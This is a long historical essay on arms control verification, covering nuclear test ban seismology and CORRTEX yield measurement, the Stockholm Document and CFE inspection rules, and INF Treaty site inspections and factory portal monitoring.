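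Satellites also cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, even when the missile is in the open. Telemetry can show how many re-entry vehicles a type of missile released in tests, but a particular missile may carry fewer. Recent proposals by some analysts to verify a future treaty without inspectors will have to deal with this gap. After Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and stopped sharing data in 2023, American officials still saw no sign that it had broken out of New START's main limits. But according to NTI's *The End of New START*, the State Department reported three years in a row that it could not confirm Russian compliance with the limit on warheads.

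## The nuclear test treaties: measuring explosions on site

Satellites can photograph a nuclear test site, but they cannot measure an explosion hundreds of metres underground. Seismometers can, because the explosion sends waves through the Earth as an earthquake does. From 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether measuring these waves from a distance was enough or whether somebody had to go to the site. The Soviet Union agreed in 1976 to allow American instruments beside its nuclear explosions, but first did so in 1988.

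### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons. But seismologists could not always tell a small test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but the two governments spent years arguing about how many visits to allow.

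The Americans started from 20 on-site inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

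A rough calculation shows why seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. If 20 visits a year covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose that five of them were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would give them a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven visits a 31 per cent chance and 20 visits a 68 per cent chance. Real inspectors should do better because they would go to the most suspicious sites first, although they might miss the evidence there. Better seismology could reduce the number of unidentified tremors, but it could not show whether a 31 per cent risk would deter Moscow.

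Some of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. In December 1962, Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten in informal conversations without an interpreter. The two sides also discussed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but Khrushchev mentioned only two or three and Kennedy wanted many more.

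When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the relative weakness of the Soviet position. His suspicion of inspection had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued it partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which both countries continued.

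### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. This avoided much of the problem of 1963, because seismologists could easily distinguish an explosion that large from an earthquake and only had to measure its yield.

The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons development.

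Under the treaty, each country would test only at designated sites. After ratification it would also give the other geological data and the yields of two tests in each distinct area, so that seismologists could calibrate their estimates. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases.)

A country might still have disguised a large weapons test as engineering. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals and making underground storage cavities. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Its text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, let a group of explosions total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side had to be able to identify each explosion and determine its yield.

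Distant seismometers struggle to do this when waves from several explosions overlap, so the Soviet Union agreed to admit American observers with measuring equipment. In practice, only the Soviets would have hosted observers, because the United States had conducted its last peaceful explosion in 1973. But an excavation site held fewer military secrets than a weapons test site.

Neither treaty was ratified for over a decade. Carter set them aside to seek a complete test ban, and both governments said they were respecting the limits in the meantime. The observers never travelled, and the two sides did not exchange calibration data until June 1988. Krass complained in 1985 that these provisions remained untested, although both sides could have learned a good deal from them about verifying a complete ban.

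### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists first average the wave measurements from many stations into a magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale. They then use a formula to convert this to a yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y* + *c*

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and *c* corrects for the geology of the test site. The Americans derived their formula from their own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, so they needed the right value of *c* for Soviet tests.

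The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains why. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion registers roughly 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher there than in Nevada. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

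The government kept its value of *b* secret, so this example uses 0.75 for illustration. Suppose the Soviets test a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons and its magnitude is 0.35 higher than it would be in Nevada. An analyst who makes no correction will overestimate log₁₀ *Y* by 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47. This multiplies the estimated yield by 10⁰·⁴⁷, or about 2.9, so a legal test appears to be about 440 kilotons. If the analyst corrects for only half the difference, the estimate is still about 257 kilotons.

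American analysts made a similar error. From 1976 the Air Force reported Soviet tests well over the limit. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but van der Vink and Paine say the panel recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

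Critics of the treaty thought the correction was wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter White House had ordered a new method that in effect halved the estimates, and that Soviet yields then nearly doubled within a year. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Soviet testing had followed a similar pattern before the treaty, and that Moscow might have moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did under the same method. I think that comparison would have persuaded a neutral observer. Statistical studies at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, also found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

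Even with the right correction, some random error remained. Officials described it as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that a cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go. A systematic error, such as a wrong value of *c*, is more dangerous because a country that understands it better than its rival can exploit it. Calibration would remove most of this systematic error.

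### A cable beside the explosion

In March 1986 President Reagan proposed that the two countries measure yields on site with an American technique called CORRTEX. He invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine it (Reagan Library, 1986).

Before the test, a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the cable's length. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The equipment records the cable shortening over a few thousandths of a second, and analysts use this to calculate the shock wave's speed, which is higher for larger explosions.

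Even large differences in yield change the shock wave's position only slightly. According to a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the shock wave is about 15.1 metres from the centre of a 150-kiloton explosion after one millisecond, and about 17.1 metres from the centre of a 300-kiloton explosion. An error of one metre in the position of the cable can therefore change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the crew has to survey the hole precisely. Analysts also need samples of the surrounding rock.

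The American government had a reasonable case for the technique, which did not rely on the yields the Soviets reported for their calibration tests. The 1974 treaty gave the United States no means of checking those yields. An official told reporters that the method had been checked in at least 100 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*. The government expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. A British minister, quoted in Hansard (1986), agreed that it was significantly more accurate than seismic methods, but added that it was not relevant to verifying a complete ban. The method requires a cable to be laid beside the test, so it cannot be used on a test that inspectors do not know about.

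The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could also reach a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated. It suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration tests and seismology after that. This would have been less intrusive, because CORRTEX required foreign crews to come to the test site for every explosion they measured. CORRTEX also required limits on the size of the canister holding the bomb and its instruments, since a large canister could distort the reading. American weapons laboratories judged that they could accept these limits for the next several years.

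### Foreign instruments in Kazakhstan

American seismologists reached the Soviet test site before the US government installed its measuring cables there. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the site. One recording, made 255 kilometres away, clearly showed a chemical explosion of only 0.01 kilotons even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so the stations revealed few secrets and helped its case for a halt by both countries.

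The two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They detonated one nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Visiting scientists measured the yield of each explosion with cables near it, and seismic stations recorded it from a distance, so the governments could compare the two methods.

In Nevada, the CORRTEX readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. By these readings, the United States had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put the yield at 140 kilotons, as planned. All three figures were within a factor of 1.3 of one another, so the experiment did not show that either method had failed. It showed that a test near the limit can produce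 a reading above it without any cheating, which American officials had been slow to concede about Soviet tests.

The United States refused to release the yield of the Semipalatinsk explosion. A Natural Resources Defense Council scientist testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish it. The former American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had never agreed to publish it. Because the yield was not released, outsiders could not make the same comparison for the Soviet site, where the dispute over geology mattered most.

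### Was the doubt an excuse?

Van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a complete test ban of exaggerating the weaknesses of seismology to delay a ban. Both authors were involved in the debate. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council.

Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post when he wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on a technique that was useless for a complete ban would help them resist one. The White House also rejected a congressional proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Less convincingly, they cite a seismic station that the Americans offered the Soviets in 1979 and then withdrew after Moscow had accepted.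 President Carter wanted a complete ban, and the stated reason for the withdrawal was the export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The charge is convincing for the 150-kiloton limit, but less so for a complete ban, which would have required monitors to find very small tests. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which may reduce the low-frequency signal by a factor of 70. The Office of Technology Assessment did not consider this credible above 10 kilotons, but it found no convincing evidence that seismologists could confidently identify such a test below 1 or 2 kilotons. The Reagan administration also did not entirely hide its motives, since it said openly that further limits on testing were against the national interest.

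### The 1990 protocols

On 1 June 1990 the two countries signed new verification protocols to both treaties. The protocols combined the cable method with seismology and gave each country more rights to monitor the other's tests as the planned yield increased.

| Planned yield | Weapons tests | Peaceful explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | On-site inspection | On-site inspection |
| Above 50 kilotons | Cable measurement, and seismic measurement at stations in the testing country | Cable measurement |
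| Group total above 150 kilotons | Not applicable | A local seismic network as well as cables |

The protocol to the US-Soviet treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions let the visiting team install the local seismic network itself while the hosts observed. For weapons tests, neither side had to admit a foreign team to explosions below the thresholds.

The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new rights at a Soviet explosion.

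## Stockholm and CFE: inspecting armies in Europe

In late August 1987, American inspectors observed a Soviet army exercise near Minsk, a year before American government scientists first measured a Soviet nuclear test on site. The Soviet Union had given up the right to refuse such inspections in September 1986 in the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 European and North American states about announcing and observing military exercises. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, it had never before let a foreign power make automatic inspections of conventional forces deep in its territory. Four years after the Stockholm Document, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) extended inspections to garrisons.

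### Why exercises came first

For the first few days, an army preparing to invade looks much like one preparing for an exercise, because both move thousands of troops out of barracks with tanks, fuel and ammunition. Satellites can photograph these movements but can't show their purpose, so NATO governments wanted advance notice of large exercises and the right to send inspectors. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged that the Stockholm agreement reduced a remote but significant risk of surprise attack, because no state could now mass forces without facing prompt questions and compulsory inspection.

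Exercises also revealed relatively few secrets. They take place in open country and last a few days. Someone who watches a tank regiment cross a river learns how well it is trained, but not how its missiles work. Since the Stockholm talks did not limit any weapons, nobody needed to inspect depots or factories.

The talks still made slow progress. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* describes how they opened in January 1984, weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. NATO proposed practical steps such as notification and inspection. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies wanted declarations, including a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The West eventually agreed to discuss a pledge against the use of force in exchange for discussion of NATO's proposals.

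By June 1986 some Western governments were ready to make concessions on inspection. A British draft compromise included some, and a West German draft offered better conditions for invited observers instead. Washington still considered inspection indispensable, but according to Kosaka, the package that British and West German diplomats gave the Soviet ambassador in July did not provide for it. Moscow then agreed to inspection, which part of NATO had been preparing to give up.

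### The dispute in the Politburo

The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, settled the matter at a meeting that summer. Coe and Vaynman, following the historian Robert Service, place the meeting in August, while Kosaka dates it to 26 June. If August is right, the leaders may already have known that they could get an agreement with much weaker inspection.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's general secretary since March 1985, took the unusual step of inviting Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, to the Politburo meeting. Grinevsky argued that inspections would benefit the Soviet Union because its own inspectors would learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreign inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were and would "see all that shame".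 Gorbachev supported Grinevsky, and the Politburo's political members outvoted the marshal.

Akhromeev then had to tell the Stockholm conference himself, at the end of August, that his country would accept inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported that he addressed the delegates in civilian dress, as a deputy defence minister, and then put on his uniform for a news conference. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before.

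Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had been telling the generals that summer that American demands for inspection were fairly harmless. He wrote in his memoirs that the old Soviet resistance to inspection had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened Soviet leaders' careers, rather than ones an enemy could use in a war. They add that inspection would have given Gorbachev a better view of his own military.

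That distinction is hard to maintain for Akhromeev's divisions. A NATO commander would have wanted to know that the units facing him were in disorder, so the marshal's embarrassment was also a military secret. Khrushchev had given much the same reason for refusing test-ban inspectors in 1963. The reason still applied in 1986, but the leadership placed less value on keeping the secret. Shevardnadze and Grinevsky were also on the winning side, and it suited them to describe their opponents as men protecting their reputations.

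Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator at the conference, who together overcame the military and the KGB. He does not think that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was decisive. His explanation fits the timing well, because the condition of Soviet divisions had presumably changed little between 1984 and 1986, but different people were deciding who could see them. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, notes that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted on-site inspection, so the reluctance was not only Soviet.

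### Quotas, aircraft and thresholds

Three disputes remained in the last weeks, including one over how to count inspections. NATO, with 16 members, wanted to limit how many each country could request, while the Warsaw Pact, with seven, wanted to limit how many each country had to receive. The final rule limited inspections received, as the Soviet side wanted, but set the limit at three a year instead of the two Akhromeev had offered. No country had to accept more than one a year from the same state. The whole Warsaw Pact would therefore receive at most 21 a year, however many NATO wanted.

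The two sides also argued about whose aircraft inspectors would use. Moscow insisted on the host's planes, so that inspectors could not bring hidden spying equipment aboard. Western diplomats feared that a host might supply defective planes to obstruct an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), and NATO suggested using neutral ones. West Germany found a deliberately vague solution: the inspecting and host countries would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement".

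The last issue to be settled was how large an exercise had to be to require notice. NATO had first proposed 6,000 troops and the Warsaw Pact 20,000. They agreed on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

### The Stockholm rules

The final text, the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), took effect on 1 January 1987. It was politically binding but not a treaty. A country had to notify all the others at least 42 days before an exercise that reached the threshold, or before a parachute drop or amphibious landing with 3,000 or more troops. Larger exercises required much more notice. An exercise with more than 75,000 troops in 1990 had to be announced by 15 November 1988. A country planning to disguise an invasion as an exercise of that size would therefore have had to announce the exercise more than a year ahead.

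The rules made one exception, for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops, to test their readiness. The government had to notify other states only when such an exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

Observers were guests who followed the host's programme, and the host could examine their binoculars. Inspectors had more freedom. A government that doubted another's compliance named an area, gave its reasons and received an answer within 24 hours. The host could dispute the reasons but could not delay the visit by doing so. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and dictaphones, and they sent a report to all 35 governments. With later treaties, this kind of visit came to be called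 a challenge inspection.

The host could keep inspectors out of defence installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft and other normally closed places inside the area. Inspectors could count tanks in a field but had no right to climb into one. The host had to keep closed areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide an exercise.

The zone covered Europe as far as the Urals, so the United States accepted inspection of its troops in West Germany but not of its bases at home. The Soviet Union opened the most populated part of its territory without getting the same access to American territory. This weakens Grinevsky's argument about learning from American forces, although the troops in West Germany were the American forces that most worried Soviet planners.

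The visit to Minsk was the first inspection under these rules. British inspectors visited an exercise in East Germany in September 1987, and Soviet inspectors visited one in Turkey in October. The governments later built on the Stockholm measures in the Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992, according to the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997).

### The CFE Treaty

The Stockholm Document let a country keep as many tanks as it liked, provided that it announced when it was going to exercise with them. By one count the Warsaw Pact had about 70,000 tanks in the early 1980s and NATO about 30,000. On 19 November 1990, the 22 members of the two alliances signed the CFE Treaty, which set equal ceilings for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals:

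| Class of equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The negotiators chose to limit weapons that an army needs to seize and hold territory and that are large enough to count. They did not limit rifles, trucks or ammunition.

Every year, each country gave the others a list of its units, down to regiments and independent battalions, with each unit's location and the number of weapons it held in each class. Inspectors could visit the listed units and storage sites, which the treaty called "objects of verification", to check the figures.

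An inspection team of up to nine people gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but named the site only after it had landed. The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. Inspectors could also request a challenge inspection, which was a search of an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. The host could refuse this request, but then had to offer reasonable assurance that it was complying with the treaty. CFE therefore gave inspectors much stronger powers to check that a declaration was correct than to check that it was complete.

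There was no quota for watching weapons being destroyed. A country that cut up its surplus tanks had to announce when and where, and any other party could send inspectors to count them before and after.

### Working out a quota

The number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many objects of verification it had. Suppose a country declared 200.

| Period | Declared-site quota | In this example | Challenge quota | In this example |
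|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% of objects | 40 | 15% of the declared-site quota | 6 |
| Each year of reductions | 10% | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| 120 days after reductions | 20% | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 30 | 23% | about 7 |

Inspection quotas were highest when the lists were new and again when the reductions were due to be complete, because a false figure would have done the most damage at those times. No single country could use more than half of another's declared-site quota in a year.

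If inspectors visited 30 of the 200 listed units each year, chosen at random, they would have a 15 per cent chance of visiting a single unit whose figures the government had falsified. If it had falsified the figures for ten units, they would have an 81 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. The quota was therefore poor at catching small violations but quite good at catching large ones, which were what NATO cared about. These odds do not apply to units missing from the list.

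### Sensitive points and shrouds

A garrison contains many things that a treaty on tanks does not cover, such as code rooms, new radios and missile guidance equipment. The host could declare a building or location a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. It could also put a cover over individual pieces of equipment.

To stop a host from hiding tanks in this way, the negotiators based inspectors' access on the size of the weapons. Inspectors had no right to enter spaces or open containers too small to hold the weapons limited by the treaty, and the protocol set the threshold at two metres. If a closed building or covered object was large enough, the escort had to say whether it held any such weapons and, if so, how many and of what type. The inspectors could record any doubts in their report.

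This was easier for tanks than it would have been for many other weapons. A covered object one metre long is too small to be a tank, so the host could keep it secret without weakening the count. The same rule would not work for an item that fits in a suitcase.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) says that the treaty also allowed brief helicopter flights and that negotiators were discussing a side agreement on much more extensive aerial inspection, but had not agreed on it when the treaty was signed.

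By their first review conference in May 1996, the parties had destroyed, converted or otherwise removed more than 58,000 weapons from their forces and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. Few arms control agreements have eliminated as much equipment. The cuts were this large partly because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991 and its former members could not afford such large armies anyway. But without inspectors, their neighbours would have had to take the cuts largely on trust.

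### Disagreement about the limits

The CFE treaty's first crisis began before any inspections. In the months before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy's coastal defences and argued that their equipment no longer counted. Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the equipment. Later that year, the Office of Technology Assessment noted international concern about Soviet bad faith but said the outstanding disputes appeared to have been resolved. Inspectors could not have settled the argument over the divisions, because both sides knew where they were and disagreed about whether their equipment counted.

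Russia then objected to the "flank" limits, which restricted how much equipment it could keep in the north and south of its European territory. It was fighting in Chechnya, which was in the southern zone, and exceeded the limits when they took effect in November 1995. The other parties agreed in 1996 to shrink the zone.

The larger difficulty was that the treaty balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which no longer existed. Former Warsaw Pact members began joining NATO in 1999. That year the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones, and Russia ratified it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as they said it had promised. Russia said the withdrawals and ratification were separate questions, and complained that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were not bound by any CFE limits.

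In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and accepting inspections. NATO members did not begin withholding their own data from Russia until November 2011. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, more than a year and a half after invading Ukraine. NATO condemned the decision, and the allies that belonged to the treaty said they would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American suspension took effect a month later.

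Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that a party becomes interested in cheating on a treaty or leaving it when the military balance has moved against that party since the signing, unless the treaty's limits are adjusted. This describes Russia's complaint about CFE fairly well, although it does not justify the complaint. The parties had tried to adjust the limits but failed because of a political dispute about Russian troops abroad.

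The adapted treaty did not enter into force because of a dispute over whether Russia had to remove its armoured vehicles from Moldova before NATO ratified the new ceilings. Inspectors could have counted every vehicle, but that would not have settled the dispute. More intrusive inspections would not have helped, because Russia's main objection was to the limits the inspectors were checking.

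## The INF Treaty: inspectors at bases and factory gates

The Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile bases more than two years before it signed the CFE Treaty. Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, American teams counted missiles at the bases and watched Soviet crews destroy them. Another team lived outside a missile factory near the Ural Mountains for almost 13 years. The United States had demanded far more access, but dropped much of that demand in August 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it.

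### Missiles that satellites could not count

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, which carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering Moscow talks on limits. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985.

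The SS-20 travelled on a vehicle, so it raised the problem of mobile launchers that SALT had left unsolved. In a 1987 speech that Coe and Vaynman cite, Kenneth Adelman, head of the American arms control agency, gave this as one reason verification had become harder.

Launchers were only part of the problem, because many missiles were not on launchers. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range missiles in November 1987, 356 of them at places such as depots, repair shops and factories. As of March 1987, the United States had still never seen an SS-20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

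### "Anytime, anywhere"

In the 1970s, American administrations asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which meant more on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the first round of INF talks and presented a detailed version of the proposal in March 1987.

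Each side would station about 200 people at 6 to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspect site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. In principle, Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter CIA headquarters. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans would then ask to see KGB headquarters, and that the Soviet Union had more to lose from that exchange. Few American officials expected the Soviet Union to accept the whole package.

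The Soviet position had already changed. In October 1986, a few months after the Politburo overruled Marshal Akhromeev on inspecting army exercises, Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik and agreed in principle to intrusive inspections. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser, show that officials preparing for Reykjavik were interested in inspecting missile factories. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection system than the Americans were prepared for, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, noted that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while the Soviets would let them inside.

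Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. But Kataev's papers are stronger evidence that Moscow was seriously considering factory inspections than Vorontsov's public remarks are, because the papers are internal documents.

In August 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that American negotiators would drop their demand for permanent inspectors at production, assembly and maintenance plants and sharply limit challenge inspections. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy did not want Soviet inspectors anywhere they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology, and Britain and West Germany did not want them near their own sensitive bases.

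The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. People in Washington called the proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the factory that made the Kellogg's cereal. A more serious risk was that inspectors might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods.

American officials also had a better argument for easing their demands. The earlier plan let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, but in July Gorbachev had agreed to give up the missiles worldwide. A complete ban would also require the Soviet Union to close the plants that assembled and maintained the missiles, which would make a secret force harder to support. The officials themselves said this reason was secondary to the objections of the intelligence agencies and the allies.

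Time magazine called the change extraordinary for Reagan, since conservatives had long insisted on the strictest possible verification. Reagan still described his proposal as "the most stringent verification regime of any arms control agreement in history". This was probably true, although earlier treaties had set a low standard. But Richard Perle, until recently a senior Pentagon official, complained that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was leading the Americans to give way on verification, according to a White House memorandum, *Telephone Conservation with Richard Perle, 11/18* (Dawson, 1987). In the final weeks, the United States was still trying to keep some of its own sites off the list.

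### Inspecting the listed sites

The final treaty opened 130 Soviet and 31 American sites to inspection, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Some of these sites were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and five Western European countries, so those governments also had to consent.

| Inspection | Purpose | Period | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declarations | July–August 1988 | Listed sites |
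| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | 1988–1991 | No yearly quota |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles | 1988–1991 | Sites being closed |
| Short-notice | Check listed and formerly listed sites | 1988–2001 | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left a factory | 1988–2001 | One factory on each side, up to 30 monitors |

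In the 60 days allowed for baseline inspections, American teams of up to ten people made 114 visits covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams made 31 visits. The inspectors needed accurate dimensions to recognize the banned missiles, so an American team went to six Soviet elimination sites, picked one missile of each type at random and measured it. All later American teams used these measurements.

At the elimination sites, crews burned, crushed, cut up or blew up the missiles while up to 20 foreign inspectors watched. Each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 this way. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to run the inspections. Its first director, Roland Lajoie, writes in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access before an elimination that August. The Soviet Union had less reason to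 keep a missile secret when it was about to destroy it.

The two countries had different numbers of missiles to destroy, so the treaty set equal ceilings. After 29 months, each could keep only enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 200 warheads, which meant 66 SS-20s or 200 single-warhead American missiles. Seven months later, both had to have none left. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads. As Richter points out, the owner removed them before destroying a missile, and the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling them.

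For a short-notice inspection, inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and had up to 24 hours to name the site. The host then had nine hours to take them there, and they could inspect the site for up to 24 hours, according to a Soviet account that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. American inspectors were especially interested in bases where SS-25s, which had a longer range and remained legal, had replaced SS-20s.

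The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 105 short-notice inspections by each side up to June 1994, the full quota for the treaty's first six years.

### The two factories

A factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. Satellites could not show which missile was inside a rail car leaving the plant. The treaty therefore let the Americans station up to 30 monitors there. They patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and inspected vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant.

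The United States had no missile that raised the same problem, but it let Soviet monitors watch a plant in Magna, Utah, for the sake of reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors until 1987 for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. It still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The monitors could stop any vehicle carrying cargo as large as a Pershing II's first stage.

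According to Harahan, decisions at one factory affected the other because each government expected equal treatment. Both governments had to provide housing for the other's monitors within a year. The Soviet monitors in Utah got apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court, while Soviet builders put up three dormitories and a sauna for the Americans at Votkinsk. An American nurse there recalled that the monitors had to ask a day in advance to leave their compound, and that Soviet escorts always went with them.

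Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were civilian contractors. To keep the new agency small, the U.S. government hired up to 23 of the 30 monitors, including engineers, linguists and chefs, through a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft.

The treaty also set a condition for ending the monitoring early. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, both countries would lose the right to watch the other's factory.

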